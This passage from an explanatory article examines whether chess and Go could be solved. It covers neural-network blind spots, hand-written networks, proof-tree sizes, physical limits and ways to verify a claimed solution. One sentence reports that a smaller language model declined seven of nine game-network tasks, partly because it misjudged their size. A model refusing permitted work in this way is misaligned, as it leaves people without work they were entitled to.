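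A weak solution of chess would need less compression. If it needed the same share of positions as the checkers database, about one in 13 million, it would have to cover about 4 × 10^37 positions, and an exponent of 0.67 would be enough to fit it in 10^25 units. The solution could also store values for only selected positions and search between them, which is how Connect Four shrinks from 89.6 GB to 46 kilobytes. None of the measured exponents include this kind of saving. But the method works for Connect Four because a search from any stored position can reach the end of the game. A chess program would need stored positions close enough together for a search to get from one to the next.

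## Whether neural networks find the compact rule

A trained neural network is another way to compress a game. It stores a strategy in a fixed number of weights and evaluates positions quickly, so a network that never made a mistake would be a compact solution. The best networks play far above human level, but it is unclear whether training can produce an exact rule or only closer and closer approximations.

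Researchers can settle whether a neural network has found the compact rule only where they know the true values, as in the chess positions that tablebases cover. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that even the world's best human players make mistakes in these positions at a noticeable rate.

### Blind spots in strong programs

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. For each position, its network outputs a probability for every legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of the game's result, called the value. The program then looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores moves with high policy probabilities and good values so far. The network is the compressed strategy, and the search adds time per move.

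*On the Road to Perfection?*, by Haque, Wei and Müller, compared Leela's moves with the tablebases in endings with three and four pieces. It tested an intermediate and a strong version of the program, with and without search. Haque's thesis of the same title added endings with five pieces. Errors made by the policy alone show what the network's weights have failed to capture. Errors that remain after search would also occur in play.

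Search can make up for a poor policy, but sometimes the policy misleads the search. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, another leading program, where White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5 per cent and another rook move 35.9 per cent. Leela searched more than a million positions without finding the checkmate, which a conventional alpha-beta search would usually find almost at once.

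*Chess AI* (2021) reports a more extreme case, a composed puzzle in which Leela missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5 per cent followed one wrong first move and 7.4 per cent followed the right one. The solution includes a sacrifice by a side that is already behind in material, so the line looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

Leela has improved since these tests, and composed puzzles are unlike the positions it trained on. But a compact strong solution would still have to handle those puzzles.

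The strongest Go programs have similar gaps. Zhou and Riis cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, lost to opponents that played unusually and was misled by small changes to a position that didn't change the best move. Later defences helped only partly. These losses are better evidence than any rating that the programs are far from perfect. Black and White can't both be losing at the start of a game of Go, so a program that loses from there with both colours must have made at least one real error.

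### Accuracy follows practice

A network's errors also give some idea of what it has learned. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of many sizes on Connect Four and compared their values with an exact solver's. Larger networks came closer to the true values. This fits the earlier *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago grows as a power of network size and of training compute.

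But the networks were most accurate on the positions they had seen most often. When a program plays itself, the nth most common position appears roughly in proportion to 1/n^α, where α is between 0.8 and 1. Common positions come early in the game, and rare ones mostly come late. The networks made larger errors on the rare positions, even though late positions should be easier and the exact solver's time fell exponentially as positions became rarer. An exact rule works equally well on common and rare positions, so these networks had probably not found one.

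A short search can correct errors in late Connect Four positions, but in chess a rare position can be as far from the end of the game as a common one.

Neumann and Gros also trained networks on checkers and Oware (another name for awari). Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. Both games tend to end in a comparatively small set of late positions, so these positions recur often in training. The proposed explanation is that large networks fit them more closely and lose accuracy on early positions that matter more. Different training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the decline doesn't mark the limit of what a network can do.

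The choice of training positions matters in chess too. Neumann and Gros point to an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), who trained the network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their networks solved more chess puzzles when training sampled all positions from human games with equal probability than when it favoured popular ones. A system looking for an exact rule could also practise on unnatural positions, but it would still need correct values to learn from.

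### How the cost of good play grows in Hex

The most encouraging measurements for optimists come from Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The program MoHex can play perfectly on all these boards, so Jones could compare the models with perfect play as well as with one another.

The computing needed to match perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board became one cell wider and longer. On the 9 × 9 board, training took a little under three hours on one graphics card. The largest networks had eight layers of 1,024 units, or about eight million weights if the layers were fully connected. The 9 × 9 board has 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38, arrangements of stones and empty cells.

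The number of arrangements grows much faster than the compute needed for training. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 multiplies the arrangements by about 130 million and the compute by seven. If compute kept growing sevenfold with each increase in board size up to 19 × 19, where Hex has about as many arrangements as Go, training would take about 35 days on a million of the same cards. This extrapolates very far from seven small boards, though Jones found that results on the smaller boards predicted those on the larger ones well.

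In Jones's matches, the best models did as well as MoHex over 128 games, with each side moving first in half. Since the first player wins Hex with perfect play, a model can match MoHex by winning whenever it moves first. The matches tested only the replies that MoHex chose. The result is good evidence that a small network with a short search can play almost perfectly from the starting position, but it doesn't show that the network has a correct answer to every reply, which a weak solution requires.

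Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might indicate that a model had found a key insight, but performance rose smoothly with computing power on every board. A model with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of their games. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computing power and the highest number won, though Jones says this match may be a coincidence. These results are what one would expect if more training added good patterns to a large stock rather than leading to a single rule, but the smoothness might also be peculiar to Hex.

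### A short rule that training misses

Nim is a more direct test because it has a short, exact rule, so researchers can check whether a network finds it. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, and the larger games added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. The five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, and the seven-heap game has 645,120.

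With five heaps, the program learned the winning opening move, giving it a probability of 97.9 per cent. With seven heaps, its policy was hardly better than a random policy at choosing winning moves. The value network's accuracy fell from 90 per cent with five heaps to just over 60 per cent with six and about 50 per cent with seven.

The first of those figures is less impressive than it looks, because exactly one in ten positions in the five-heap game is lost for the player to move. If every position counted equally, a network that always answered "won" would also score 90 per cent. The policy results and individual positions are more informative.

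In one of those positions, the five heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 objects. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. The policy assigned a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. The search had not found the winning move after more than four million simulations, which is over a thousand for every position in the game.

Nim is hard for a neural network to learn because its rule depends on parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. If one heap is hidden, the others generally give no clue about who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chess or Go board usually gives a reasonable idea. A network that has learned part of the rule for Nim therefore predicts little better than one that has learned none of it, so training can't improve its predictions gradually.

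Two further experiments support this explanation:

- In the five-heap game, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables and left the rest of the program unchanged. The policy became about 80 per cent accurate, roughly twice as accurate as before.
- They then changed the rules so that each player owned some of the heaps and could take objects only from those. The best strategy is now to take one object at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training.

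Zhou and Riis used a small program that searched only 50 to 100 simulations per move during training. They expect larger boards to remain out of reach without changes to the method, such as building in some of the mathematics of these games. They don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero's methods can never master Nim.

They also distinguish a "champion", which gets the best result from the usual starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position. The terms correspond roughly to weak and strong solutions. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two and 100 heaps of one. A champion only needs to remember to take the heap of two, because every later move takes one of the remaining single objects. An expert has to recognise whether the number of heaps of one is odd or even in any position that still has the heap of two.

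Self-play can miss a compact solution even when one is known to exist, as in Nim. Today's chess networks haven't found a compact rule for chess, but that is weak evidence against a rule that doesn't improve play until it is fully learned. A superintelligence wouldn't have to rely on self-play, though. It could reason about the game, as people did to find the rule for Nim.

### Networks written by hand

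A small network can represent the rule for Nim, but its weights are hard to find. Garrido Merchán had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, write networks for ten games without training them. The model chose every weight by reasoning from the rules, and it could run code and solve small games exhaustively while doing so.

The networks consist of units that add up their inputs and output the total, or zero if the total is negative. If k inputs are each 0 or 1, adding them and subtracting k − 1 gives an output of 1 only when all are 1, so one unit can check whether several conditions hold together. Two units can compute the exclusive-or that Nim requires. If f(x) is the larger of x and 0, and a and b are each 0 or 1, then f(a + b) − 2f(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when exactly one of a and b is 1. A network with 4,323 weights and biases plays three-pile Nim perfectly in all 512 positions with up to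 seven objects per pile.

For games without such a formula, the model wrote a ranked list of tactical conditions, such as "this move wins" and "this move blocks a win". Each condition outweighs all the lower ones combined. The model then compared the network's choices with an exhaustive solution. For each position where the network chose wrongly, the model added an "override", a unit that recognises that position and forces the correct move. The number of overrides measures how much of perfect play the listed conditions do not capture.

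| Game | Positions | Overrides | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 | 0% |
| Wythoff's game, two piles | 64 | 57 | 89% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 1.8% |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 | 4,095 | 556 | 13.6% |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 | 0.72% |
| Othello, 4 × 4 | 45,387 | 2,537 | 5.6% |

All six networks play perfectly, but all except the Nim network rely partly or wholly on a stored table built by enumeration. The share of overrides doesn't rise steadily with the size of the game. Dots and Boxes needs many overrides because the obvious rule, completing a box whenever possible, has many exceptions.

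Garrido Merchán's Proposition 3 gives a condition under which such a table must grow. Suppose the network checks k yes-or-no conditions for each of A possible moves. The answers can form at most 2^(kA) patterns, and without overrides the network must choose the same move in every position with the same pattern. Each position where that move is wrong needs an override. If k and A stay fixed while the number of positions grows, the table must grow too, unless nearly all the positions that share a pattern also share a correct move.

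Garrido Merchán claims that a network's size or precision must grow only for Wythoff's game, in which players take any number of objects from one of two piles or the same number from both. The lost positions are the pairs (⌊nφ⌋, ⌊nφ²⌋), where n is a whole number, φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. The first few pairs after (0, 0) are (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7). Because φ is irrational, a network of fixed size and limited precision cannot keep identifying these pairs correctly as the piles grow without limit.

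The proposition doesn't quite fit this example, because it assumes a fixed number of moves, and in Wythoff's game that number grows with the piles. More importantly, an ordinary program can find any lost pair by multiplying by φ to enough digits. Wythoff's game has a compact solution even though these networks need a growing table for it, so a large override table doesn't show that a game lacks a compact solution.

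### Two endgames that the rules could not finish

The hardest games in the set are two chess endings: king and rook against king, and king and queen against king. The networks for these endings had tactical conditions but no overrides. Garrido Merchán tested the networks in every legal position and then in 3,000 full games of each ending against an opponent that always chose the most awkward reply.

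| Test | King and rook | King and queen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions with the stronger side to move | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Gives checkmate when one move is enough | 84.9% | 100% |
| Chooses a move that brings checkmate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Wins the full game | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5 per cent of games. The queen network never lost its queen or allowed an avoidable stalemate, so every position it reached was still winning, but in about 91 per cent of games it moved its pieces around without winning until it ran out of moves. In a game where pieces can move back and forth, a strategy has to make progress as well as preserve the win. A scoring function that returns only win, draw or loss would have the same problem unless it also accounted for the moves left before the fifty-move draw.

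Garrido Merchán concludes that these networks work when a single local check determines the move and fail when many correct decisions have to combine into a plan. The comparison is uneven because only the smaller games had overrides. When Claude Opus 5 attempted the same task independently, it also built a version of each chess network that contained the exact distance to checkmate for every position. These versions forced checkmate from every position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. Claude Opus 5's rule-based versions could force checkmate from only 8.66 per cent of positions with the rook and 29.16 per cent with the queen.

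This type of network can hold a perfect strategy for both endings, but the only perfect versions contained a full table, and no model derived a compact strategy. That isn't evidence that none exists, since chess beginners learn to win both endings with methods that fit on a page. Those methods involve a plan, such as driving the king towards the edge of the board, that is hard to express as a separate score for each move.

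Garrido Merchán also tested networks for Connect Four and Othello on standard boards, which are too large for an override table. The networks beat a random player in 86 to almost 100 per cent of games, but lost all 1,600 games against programs that searched three or four moves ahead. He attributes these defeats to the lack of search, but the searching programs also used a separately written evaluation, so the matches don't isolate the effect of search.

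Six further attempts, using other language models from three providers, produced broadly similar results. One needed exactly the same number of overrides for small Connect Four, 751, and three more reached the same count of positions. Claude Opus 5's networks for standard Connect Four and Othello won about a third of their games against some searching programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, declined seven of the nine tasks, partly because it overestimated the number of positions in small Connect Four by a factor of about a thousand. Five open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters all failed at Nim when they had to answer without running code.

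These experiments provide little evidence about whether a language model could discover an unknown rule. The exclusive-or rule for Nim has been known for more than a century, and the models only had to encode it in their weights.

### When nearly every game is a draw

Nobody can count errors directly in full-board chess, but correspondence chess gives some indirect evidence. Players have days to choose each move and may use computer programs, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This is what we would expect if perfect play leads to a draw and the best players, using programs, almost never make a losing mistake.

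The draws don't prove it, however. If White could force a win from the starting position, every drawn game would contain at least one mistake by White that gave up the win. Players and programs would have missed these mistakes, and the results would look the same as they do now. The players also consult similar programs, which may miss the same mistakes. KataGo's losses show how long a program's weakness can go unnoticed when opponents play in the usual way.

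A player can also make imprecise moves, reach a slightly worse position and still draw, so a program could draw almost every game while misjudging many positions. A high drawing rate is therefore poor evidence that anyone is close to a strong solution.

If chess is a draw, a weak solution has room for error and might need far fewer than the 10 billion weights GistNoesis suggested for perfect play. An existing chess program, given a few minutes per move, might already hold the draw against every possible opponent. If so, it would be a compact weak solution, even though nobody had proved it.

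## How large a proof must be, and how a claimed solution could be checked

Even if an existing chess program already holds the draw against every opponent, someone would still have to prove it. The direct way is to produce a proof tree. For a draw, the tree has two halves, one showing that White can always get at least a draw and the other showing the same for Black. Each half contains one good move for that side at each of its turns and every legal reply by the opponent.

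### The smallest proof tree

Suppose a game lasts exactly four moves, with three choices at each, and perfect play leads to a draw. The game has 3^4 = 81 possible endings.

To prove that the first player can get at least a draw, we pick one move for that player on each turn and check every reply. That leaves 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 endings. The proof for the second player covers 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 9 endings. The two sets share one ending, reached when both players follow their chosen moves. The whole proof therefore needs 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 endings instead of 81. If the game were a win for one side, nine would be enough.

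With b choices per turn and d turns, the same argument gives b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 endings, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a long game this is roughly b^(d/2), the square root of the total number of endings. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that no search can establish the exact value of such a tree by examining fewer endings. *Alpha Beta*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, traces the formula back to Levin in 1961.

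Alpha-beta search reaches this minimum if it always tries the best move first. Once it has established that one opening move leads to a draw, it needs only one good reply to each of the other opening moves and can skip the other replies. Always choosing the best move is already perfect play, so even a perfect player would have to examine this many endings to prove the result by search. A superintelligence could find the 17 endings without examining the other 64, but it would still have to check all 17.

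Ordinary programs already waste little effort in this way. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) collected figures for four early chess programs, which examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum number of positions in searches of limited depth. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) provides a comparable figure for an actual solution. The team gave about 15.1 million positions to its search programs, and 3.3 million of them turned out to be necessary, so perfect foresight would have cut that part of the work by a factor of 4.6.

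Merging positions that arise from different orders of moves shrinks the proof further. Plaat and colleagues found that it reduced the minimal tree by a factor of four for chess searches nine moves deep, and by a factor of nine for checkers searches 15 moves deep. A prover can also choose the move that is easiest to prove sufficient, such as a series of checks that leaves the opponent few replies. Finding the smallest such proof would mean comparing every possible proof, which is infeasible beyond shallow depths. A superintelligence might gain more from steering the game towards simple positions than from ordering moves better.

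Over a whole game, the estimate depends heavily on whether identical positions are merged. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that an ideal alpha-beta search of checkers without merging would visit about 10^21 positions, which is more than the game has. Chess is similar, since the square root of Shannon's estimate of 10^120 games is 10^60, far above the 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. The square root in the alpha-beta bound applies to the number of games, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the positions a proof needs.

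### Searching a tree without knowing its structure

Theorists have also asked how well any search can do when the endings follow no pattern. In their model, a program can learn an ending's value only by looking at it, and an adversary may have arranged the values to make the search as hard as possible. Let N be the number of endings.

| Method | Endings or steps needed |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed order of search, worst case | N |
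| Random order, two choices per turn | about N^0.753 |
| Random order, 30 choices per turn | about N^0.82 |
| Quantum computer | about N^0.5 |

Checking replies in random order helps because an adversary can't put the good reply at the end of the list. If one of two replies is good, a program that picks at random finds it first half the time, so it looks at 1.5 replies on average. Michael Saks and Avi Wigderson proved in 1986 that a randomised form of alpha-beta achieves the exponents above and that no other randomised method does better on uniform trees. The quantum method developed from 2007 work by Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann, and theorists have shown that its exponent is also the best possible. For a tree with 10^120 endings, random search would need about 10^98 steps and quantum search about 10^60.

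Intelligence can't beat these limits, because in this model the value of one ending gives no information about any other. In a real game, the rules connect the endings, and a player who understands the connections can settle many at once. The exclusive-or rule for Nim avoids the search entirely in this way. A superintelligence could do better than the table only by finding such connections in the rules of chess or Go.

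### What share of the positions a proof has needed

The checkers and Othello solutions show how much their solvers reduced the search by using each game's structure. If a game has S positions and its solution examined S^c of them, a smaller exponent c means a greater reduction.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that their forward search for checkers covered about 10^14 positions. Adding the 3.9 × 10^13 positions in the endgame database gives 1.4 × 10^14. Checkers has 5 × 10^20 positions, so c, the ratio of the base-10 logarithms, is 14.15 / 20.70, or 0.68. Takizawa searched 1.5 × 10^18 of about 10^28 Othello positions, so c is 18.18 / 28, or 0.65.

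The smaller Othello figure that Considine lists, 1.5 × 10^9, leaves out the positions that Edax searched to settle each position on the list. Using it anyway would give an exponent of 0.33 and suggest that 10^15 positions are enough for chess.

The savings have been smaller for Go on small boards. The 5 × 6 solution by Kharma and Schintke took about 1.6 × 10^12 steps, and there are 3^30, or 2.1 × 10^14, ways to arrange stones on that board. The exponent is therefore at least 0.85, although the steps include many repeat visits.

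The next table is arithmetic and not a forecast. It applies these exponents, and a square root for comparison, to chess and full-sized Go.

| Exponent | Taken from | Chess | Go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | assumption | 10^22 | 10^85 |
| 0.65 | Othello | 10^29 | 10^111 |
| 0.68 | checkers | 10^30 | 10^116 |
| 0.85 | Go on 5 × 6 | 10^38 | 10^145 |

Two games are too few to give a reliable range, and chess lacks the features that made both of them easier to solve, so its true exponent could easily be higher. At the speed Takizawa reports for Edax, a billion processor cores would need about 100,000 years to search 10^29 positions. That is infeasible today, but far closer to feasible than searching 10^111.

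### What physics allows

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Bremermann conjectured that no computer can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. A mass m contains energy mc². A computer that represents bits as energy levels has to tell those levels apart, and by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle this takes longer when the levels are closer together. It can therefore distinguish at most mc²/h levels per second, where h is Planck's constant. For one gram, this is about 1.4 × 10^47, which he rounded up.

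At that rate, one gram could process a bit for every legal chess position in a few thousandths of a second. Bremermann calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the Earth's whole history, could process about 10^93 bits, which is smaller than the number of Go positions by a factor of 10^77. All the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10^56 grams, could have processed roughly 10^121 bits since the Big Bang, still far fewer than the number of Go positions.

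Bremermann's own example was the 10^120 possible games of chess. He concluded that raw speed would never solve such problems, and that "we must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks". One such trick is merging identical positions that arise in different games, which reduces chess to 10^44 positions, well within his limit.

Energy is a second constraint. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, now usually written as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. In the table, each step is assumed to erase one bit.

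| Task | Steps | Least energy | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, every position | 10^44 | 3 × 10^23 J | 19 days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| Chess, at Othello's exponent | 10^29 | 3 × 10^8 J | the charge in a large electric car's battery |
| Go, every position | 10^170 | 3 × 10^149 J | 10^79 times the energy in all ordinary matter in the observable universe |
| Go, at Othello's exponent | 10^111 | 3 × 10^90 J | 10^20 times that energy |

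Real computers erase many bits for each position and release far more heat per bit than the minimum, so the chess figures are unrealistically low. They show only that this law of physics doesn't rule out a proof for chess.

Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to make any computation reversible. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backward to clear its memory. This takes extra time and space but has no minimum energy per step. A reversible computer would still be subject to Bremermann's limit, so it couldn't list the positions of Go either.

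With the same exponent as checkers, a Go proof would contain 10^116 positions and take about a hundred-thousandth of all the computation the observable universe could have performed. An exponent of about 0.17 would reduce the proof to 10^29 positions, the estimate for chess, but no solution of a game as hard as checkers or Othello has had an exponent near that low. A superintelligence with enormous resources could conceivably solve chess by combining better search with brute force, but to solve Go it would have to find structure that makes nearly all of the search unnecessary.

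### Why a perfect record proves nothing

If a superintelligence announced that it had solved chess, playing against it could not prove the claim, however many games it won.

In *The Fable of the Chessmaster*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes a man who claims to be God, beats Garry Kasparov and then says that nobody can ever beat him when he plays white. A nerd in the crowd objects that there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. Even if the man won every day for a century, some untried sequence might still beat him.

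Lipton (2015), in *Playing Chess with the Devil*, imagines a program that is perfect except in a single position. If we tested a billion random positions every second for the age of the universe, our chance of finding that position would be about one in 10^18. An opponent who knew the position might reach it in every game.

Good results don't prove that a player understands the game. A lecture for Stanford's *Computation for Puzzles and Games* (2022) explains how a poor player can win or draw at least half of ten games against grandmasters. The player takes White in five games and Black in five, pairs each White game with a Black one, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game of the pair. The player then either wins one game and loses the other, or draws both.

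A single loss is enough to refute the claim that a program is unbeatable, but confirming the claim takes evidence other than game results.

| Evidence | What the prover must do | What the checker must do | Risk of accepting a false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full proof tree | find and supply every branch | go through every branch | only bugs and hardware faults |
| Short proof in a proof assistant | find a short proof, if one exists | run the assistant and read the theorem | errors in the assistant or in the stated rules |
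| Interactive proof | answer questions that can require vast computation | ask random questions and do some arithmetic | as small as the checker wants |

### Checking every branch

Checking a proof tree takes no skill at chess, and it doesn't matter who found the moves or how. The checker confirms that the tree gives a legal move wherever the winning or drawing side is to move, and every legal reply wherever the opponent is. Each branch must end in a position whose value the rules determine or the checker has already established.

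A proof's size can make it hard to store and check. Storing the whole checkers tree would have taken many tens of terabytes, so Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the top part, about 10^7 positions. When someone follows a line past the stored part, a program recomputes the rest of that line in roughly two minutes. Recomputing from every stored position would take one computer about 38 years. A chess tree of 10^29 positions would be about 10^15 times as large as the whole checkers search.

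Even if a solution is a small program that supposedly never loses, a checker who can only run it must still try every sequence of replies an opponent could make.

Long computations also go wrong. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that the checkers result was "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". The computers miscopied one bit every few months, and the team had to restart from each error it caught. Takizawa relied mainly on error-correcting memory, and he published his data and programs so that others could repeat any part of the work.

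A random error deep in a tree will probably do no harm, because another move usually leads to the same result. Kharma and Schintke tested this by deliberately making their Go solver accept wrong proofs. They introduced 90,883 faults into about 23,000 runs, and only one fault changed a result. This suggests that random errors from cosmic rays or faulty chips are a small risk, but a dishonest prover would choose where to put its errors. One false value on the critical line could change the answer, and a checker who sampled a few branches would almost certainly miss it.

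In Go, proofs under superko also depend on the history of the game, and nobody has worked out a format that would let an outsider check them. Kharma and Schintke therefore published their solver and the exact command for every run. Earlier researchers who solved empty Go boards had not released their programs, so nobody could repeat their calculations. The line of best play they published for the 4 × 7 board also fails under superko, because White can deviate at move 26 and hold Black to a margin of three points.

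### Checking a short proof

A mathematical proof can cover all the branches at once. For a weak solution of chess, it might define a class of positions that are safe for White and then prove three statements:

1. The starting position is in the class.
2. From every position in the class with White to move, White has a move after which every reply by Black leads back into the class or ends the game without a win for Black.
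3. White is never in checkmate in a position in the class.

Together these prove that White can at least draw. A similar proof for Black would show that the game is a draw. Liang and Li's strategy for Treblecross works in much the same way.

If a superintelligence wrote such a proof in Lean or another proof assistant, people wouldn't need to understand it. The proof assistant would check every step, and longer proofs would take longer to check. People would only need to read the formal version of the rules and the final theorem, and trust the small part of the proof assistant that does the checking. A short proof of this kind would make a superintelligence's claim far easier to believe than 10^29 positions would.

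A compact solution may not have a short proof. The three statements may be true only because of vast numbers of unrelated cases. A mixture of reasoning and computation might then work best, as it did for the four-colour theorem. This theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 mathematicians reduced the problem to a finite list of cases and had a computer check them. Schaeffer and colleagues recall that some mathematicians distrusted the result. Georges Gonthier addressed much of that concern in 2005 by using a proof assistant to check the entire argument.

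### Questioning the prover

An interactive proof can convince a checker without giving a reason the checker could follow. For example, suppose someone claims to taste the difference between two brands of cola. We choose a brand at random and pour it while the taster looks away, then ask the taster to name it, and we repeat this fifty times. A taster who can't tell the brands apart has about a one in 10^15 chance of naming all fifty correctly.

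Computer scientists have found similar ways to question a prover about huge calculations. Suppose a superintelligence supplies a compact program that labels every chess position with its value and the number of moves to the end. As in the argument for Meyer's theorem, the labels are correct if they are consistent at every position. The superintelligence therefore has to convince us that the number of inconsistencies is zero, because we can't count them ourselves.

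A method from around 1990 checks such counts with polynomials. For a small example, let x and y each be 0 or 1, and let f(x, y) = x + y − xy, which is 1 when at least one of them is 1. The prover claims that f equals 1 in three of the four cases. The prover and checker do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is x + 1. The checker sets x to 0 and then to 1 and adds the results, 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim.
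2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 17. The formula gives 18, so the prover must now show that f(17, 0) + f(17, 1) = 18.
3. The prover sends f(17, y) = 17 − 16y. The checker confirms that 17 + 1 = 18 and picks a random number for y, say 5.
4. The formula gives 17 − 80 = −63, which is 38 modulo 101. The checker computes f(17, 5) directly, gets 38 as well, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a count of two. The first formula would have to add up to 2, so it couldn't be x + 1. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so at most one of the 101 choices of x would let the lie go unnoticed. After any other choice, the prover would have to defend another false statement in the next round, and the checker does the last calculation alone. With two rounds, a lying prover has at most a 2 in 101 chance of escaping detection. Using a much larger prime than 101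 makes that chance negligible.

For chess, the unknowns would include the 149 bits that identify a position, so the method would take at least 149 rounds, and more for a complicated program. The checker never has to visit all the positions.

Adi Shamir extended this kind of method to every problem in PSPACE. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) states the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs that a fast checker can follow. Lecture notes from Aaronson's course on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a superintelligent alien who claims that White wins at chess. The alien and the checker turn chess into a different game, played with polynomials, in which the checker's best strategy is to move at random. If the alien wins this game, we should believe it could also beat anyone at chess.

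Yuen points out in *A visit from Alice and Bob* that the theorem covers chess and Go on growing boards only if the number of moves has a polynomial limit. The theorem guarantees only that the checker's work grows polynomially with board size, so it doesn't give the amount of work needed to check a solution for the 8 × 8 board.

The prover's work is the greater obstacle. In the small example, the prover had to evaluate f at x = 17, which isn't a legal value of a bit. In the polynomial version of chess, the alien would have to answer questions about arrangements that correspond to no chess position, and being able to play perfect chess wouldn't give it those answers. The general method computes them by adding up terms for every possible input, about 7 × 10^44 of them for 149 bits. University of Washington lecture notes on a simpler protocol point out that the prover has to solve a problem at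 least as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula. They list how much power a prover needs as an open question.

An interactive proof would therefore let us check the solution without enumerating the game, but the superintelligence might have to enumerate it to give the proof, even if it had found perfect play without doing so. For Go, that computation would exceed Bremermann's limit for the whole universe, unless the structure that made the game solvable also gave a quick way to evaluate the proof's polynomials.

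The method also requires the rules to be written out. According to Aaronson and colleagues, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser showed that interactive proofs can fail when part of the problem is a black box that the prover and checker can only query. The checker then has no formula to turn into a polynomial.
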